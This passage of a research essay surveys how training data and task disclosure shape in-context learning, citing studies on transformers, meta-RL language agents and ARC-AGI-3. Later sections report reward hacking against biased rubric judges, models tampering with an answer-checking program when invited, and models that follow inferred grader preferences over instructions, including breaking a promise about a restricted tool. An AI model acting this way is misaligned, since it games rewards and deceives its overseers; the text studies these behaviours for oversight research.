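Labelling every training document would not reveal the task either. A label such as "recipe" does not specify the dish, the writer's habits or much else that the next paragraph will depend on. A language model also needs in-context learning to use a revealed task, because a prompt may describe a task that nobody has described before, and the model has to work out what to do from the prompt. In the maze, the mark always means the same thing, so training can store its meaning in the weights.

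### Learning from context or storing the answers

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of the training data produce in-context learning. Their transformers saw eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth picture. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so a transformer could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The researchers tested copying with new characters whose randomly assigned labels appeared only in the context, and recall with familiar characters that were absent from the context.

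As the share of bursty sequences rose, and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, networks copied from the context more often and recalled less well from their weights. A single network learned both abilities when a few characters appeared very often and most appeared rarely, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language. Recurrent networks of similar size trained on the same data did not learn to copy from the context, although such networks do learn within an episode when hidden tasks require it.

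These results count against premise 3. Because the labels were fixed, the network could have answered bursty sequences from its weights alone, yet in-context learning formed anyway. It was probably useful early on, when the network had not yet memorised hundreds of characters.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, that in-context learning can fade as a network memorises the labels. They trained on the same kind of pictures as the earlier study, but for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly gave way to stored labels, even though the context always contained the answer. In the lever game, by contrast, it seemed that a network might pick up the similar habit of switching levers early in training and then have no reason to lose it. Deeper networks did not keep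 in-context learning longer. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorise, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it from fading.

Training on revealed tasks for long enough could wear away the ability to adapt, but much of the machinery behind that ability can remain after it disappears from behaviour. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small two-layer networks and tested them with labels swapped in the context. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, the context now paired X with 25 and Y with 24. A network that learns from context answers 25 when asked about X. By the end of training, the networks answered 24, but only when 24 appeared somewhere in the context. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was therefore a hybrid, and it reused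 the second layer almost unchanged. Most of the change was in the first layer, so later training might be able to restore in-context learning with little additional training.

### How many tasks it takes

Variety in the training tasks also affects whether a network can learn new tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict a number y from a list of eight numbers x. In each task, y was a weighted sum of the eight inputs plus noise, and the network had to infer the weighting from up to 16 examples. They varied the number of weightings in training and tested the networks on new ones.

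With a single input, the two possible strategies are easy to compare. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 3, and the examples now come from a line with slope 2.4. An ideal predictor for the training tasks becomes more and more certain that the slope is 3, because 3 is the closer of the two it knows. Ridge regression, a standard method that assumes the slope could be anything but is probably not very large, estimates it as

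Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If Σx² is 16, Σxy is 38.4 and σ² is 0.25, the estimate is about 2.36.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. The behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the larger networks towards the stored answers below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though the stored answers would still have scored better in training. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

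These networks solved tasks missing from training almost as well as possible, so learning within an episode may not be only a matter of locating the task within a large family. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of generalization to tasks with zero probability in training, for a different measure of diversity.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, come closest to testing what happens when a designer reveals the task. Their networks predicted sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before it. A task was one table of these dependencies. With fewer than about 94 tables in training, the networks memorised them. With more, they learned a general method that estimates the table from the sequence. If there were fewer than about 7,000 tables, the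 networks eventually switched from this method to memorised tables. The researchers estimated the 7,000 figure by extrapolation.

The researchers then fed a label giving the table's true identity into a late layer of the network, and the first threshold rose about tenfold. The label made memorising faster, so the network came to rely on memorised tables before the general method could form. This is fairly direct support for premise 3 as a tendency, but networks trained on enough tables still learned the general method while the label was available. The label was also arbitrary, like a Procgen seed, and couldn't have described a new table. A description in words might have a different effect.

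The topic model helps to explain why variety matters. A network can learn to count words from an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of topics. To store the topics, it has to estimate about D × K probabilities. If the training set has N documents of T words each, the best possible learner's average prediction error exceeds that of a predictor that knows the topics by about

DK / (2NT)

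With 512 topics, a 32-word vocabulary and 12,800 documents of 128 words each, the excess is 0.005, so the learner has nearly mastered the topics. With 100 times as many topics and the same data, it would still be far from mastering them, and counting would work better. Cagnetta and Christensen found that trained transformers follow this pattern closely. In another test, with a 64-word vocabulary, a network trained on 32 topics predicted new topics worse than a uniform guess. One trained on 8,192 topics did about as well on new topics as the counting rule.

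A designer who wants to limit adaptation through data should therefore use few tasks and plenty of data on each. This is task restriction again, and the network still adapts by recognising which stored task it faces. The thresholds from these studies cannot be applied to a general language model, since they range from about 94 to over 16,000 even in toy problems. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks. Any sensible count of tasks would surely be far above these thresholds.

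Later training can still shift the balance. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning a full language model on different collections of prompts can make it rely more on the context or more on its weights. But removing the model's reliance on context would also remove its ability to follow new instructions.

### Stated tasks and unstated criteria

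In the reinforcement learning that follows, a prompt can describe a task in full and still leave out how the answer will be graded. For example, a coding task may specify the program but keep the tests secret. If the episode ends after one submission, the model gets no evidence about the tests that it can use, as in a lever game with a single pull. If it can see which tests fail and try again, the tests become a hidden part of the task that is worth inferring.

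In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, a second model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that many of these criteria are generic templates, such as "uses clear language", that recur across prompts. Training can build such a criterion into the weights whether or not the prompt mentions it.

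The same is true of criteria that nobody intended. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a judge that had planted biases, such as a preference for answers containing self-praise. In several, the biased judge's scores kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off. This is reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured.

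Writing down the criteria does not make them match what the developers want. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained with rubrics for medical consultations, reports that the models' scores improved on the criteria used in training but worsened on held-out criteria. Two outside judge models, which saw no rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. Showing the rubric to the model would probably not have helped, because the model was already satisfying it. The missing information was what a good doctor would want that nobody had written down.

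*Rubric Dropout* instead proposes hiding more from the model. At each training step, it scores all the answers to a prompt on the same random subset of the criteria. The model cannot tell which subset applies and gets no feedback while it writes, so it has a reason to meet every criterion but no reason to investigate which ones count. Withholding information rewards learning within an episode only if the model can discover that information during the episode.

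Disclosure can change which situations trigger a behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles where a model can cheat by tampering with the program that checks its answer. The training prompt included a line inviting the model to do this, and two models did so almost every time. When the researchers removed the line for testing, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had apparently learned to cheat when invited, which is less worrying than learning to cheat whenever possible. But they had still learned how to cheat, and a similar invitation might bring the behaviour back.

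### Training language agents to explore

Some developers deliberately reward language agents for finding things out. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection that it could read during the next one. Their method, LaMer, credits actions in one attempt with reward from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each step from one attempt to the next.

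Rewarding success on a second attempt can change the best strategy. Suppose an agent gets a second attempt if the first fails, and success on the second attempt earns 0.6 times as much reward. A direct approach succeeds 50% of the time on each attempt, so its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65. A more exploratory first attempt succeeds only 40% of the time, but it reveals information that raises the chance of success on the second attempt to 90%. Its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72. Exploring first is therefore better here, although the direct approach would be better if only the first attempt counted.

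The table shows the percentage of tasks that LaMer and the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the study solved within one attempt and within three.

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

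In Minesweeper and the shopping task, which hide part of the situation, LaMer did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt but much better by the third. It also did better on kinds of household tasks that were missing from training. For example, it succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for reinforcement learning.

The Sokoban result is more of a problem for the proposal. Sokoban hides nothing, so an ideal player would learn nothing from a failed attempt. But this model cannot work out every solution in advance, so a failure can show it a consequence it could have calculated but didn't. Premise 2 therefore holds only for agents that can make full use of what they see. For weaker agents, repeated attempts reward learning even when the task is fully revealed, and a designer who wants to avoid that would have to limit each task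 to one attempt.

In the study, agents that carried only their written reflections from one attempt to the next solved 80.5% of Minesweeper tasks, compared with 74.4% for agents that also kept the full record. This is useful for oversight because people can read, edit or delete written reflections, unlike the activations of a recurrent network.

Written notes have not been enough for every task. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When it launched in March, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has since reported that the model scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6% when the system also preserved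 its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With this second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Current models can therefore infer unstated rules and goals very efficiently, though we can't tell from these scores how much of the ability comes from text prediction and how much from later training on hidden tasks. The scores also suggest that restricting a model to readable memory can substantially reduce its performance, although the two arrangements also differ in ways other than readability.

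In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For one maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. The model builds this search during the episode, for a goal it has inferred. Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns search inside the trained network, so a planner written as a separate program doesn't by itself make the model a mesa-optimizer, though it does make part of the search easy to inspect.

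### Guessing what the grader wants

A language model may also try to work out how it is being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight and feedback that come from outside the given scenario. OpenAI describes a model that correctly recognised a test of its alignment but wrongly concluded that the test rewarded following every instruction, when the intended behaviour was to refuse dangerous ones. The post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that one model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as its capabilities training went on.

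No published experiment appears to have trained the same language model with and without its grading criteria in the prompt and then measured how much it tries to infer the grader's aims. The closest experiment changes what a model believes about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents indicated that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. Setting the grader's preference against the developer's helps rule out the simpler explanation that the documents merely brought the style to mind.

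They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before its safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or completion, and the early version was much less sensitive to this.

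To check their method, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to exploit its graders. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method seems to detect what it is meant to. But it cannot show whether disclosure would have made a difference, because every version of o3 came from the same training run.

The missing experiment could combine these methods. One group of models would train on coding tasks with the full tests in the prompt, and another on the same tasks with the tests withheld. A third group would see tests that sometimes differ from the ones used for grading. Researchers could measure the grader gap in each group. Premise 3 implies a small gap in the first group, since those models never need to guess the tests. A large gap is also plausible, because a model that reads the tests before every task may learn to pass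 them and ignore the rest of the prompt.

### What disclosure can still change

Pretraining on text prediction already rewards in-context learning, so revealing tasks in later training cannot prevent that ability from forming. It can still affect how often the model benefits from using the ability to probe its surroundings. For example, a model has less reason to test which actions a database allows if the prompt states the rules. Stated criteria also let a human reviewer check the model's behaviour against them, as well as its plans where the reasoning is readable.

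These benefits depend on the prompt being accurate. If a forbidden shortcut sometimes scores better than an honest solution, the model can score higher by working out what the grader rewards instead of relying on the prompt, much as an agent gains by switching levers when the light is sometimes wrong. To reduce this incentive, a developer would need to fix the grader rather than write a longer prompt.

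A designer also cannot assume that the model will believe what it reads. Højmark and colleagues used training documents, rather than the prompt, to teach their models what graders reward, because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. In the lever game, a reliable light is enough to reveal the task, but a language model also has to judge in context whether its prompt is reliable.
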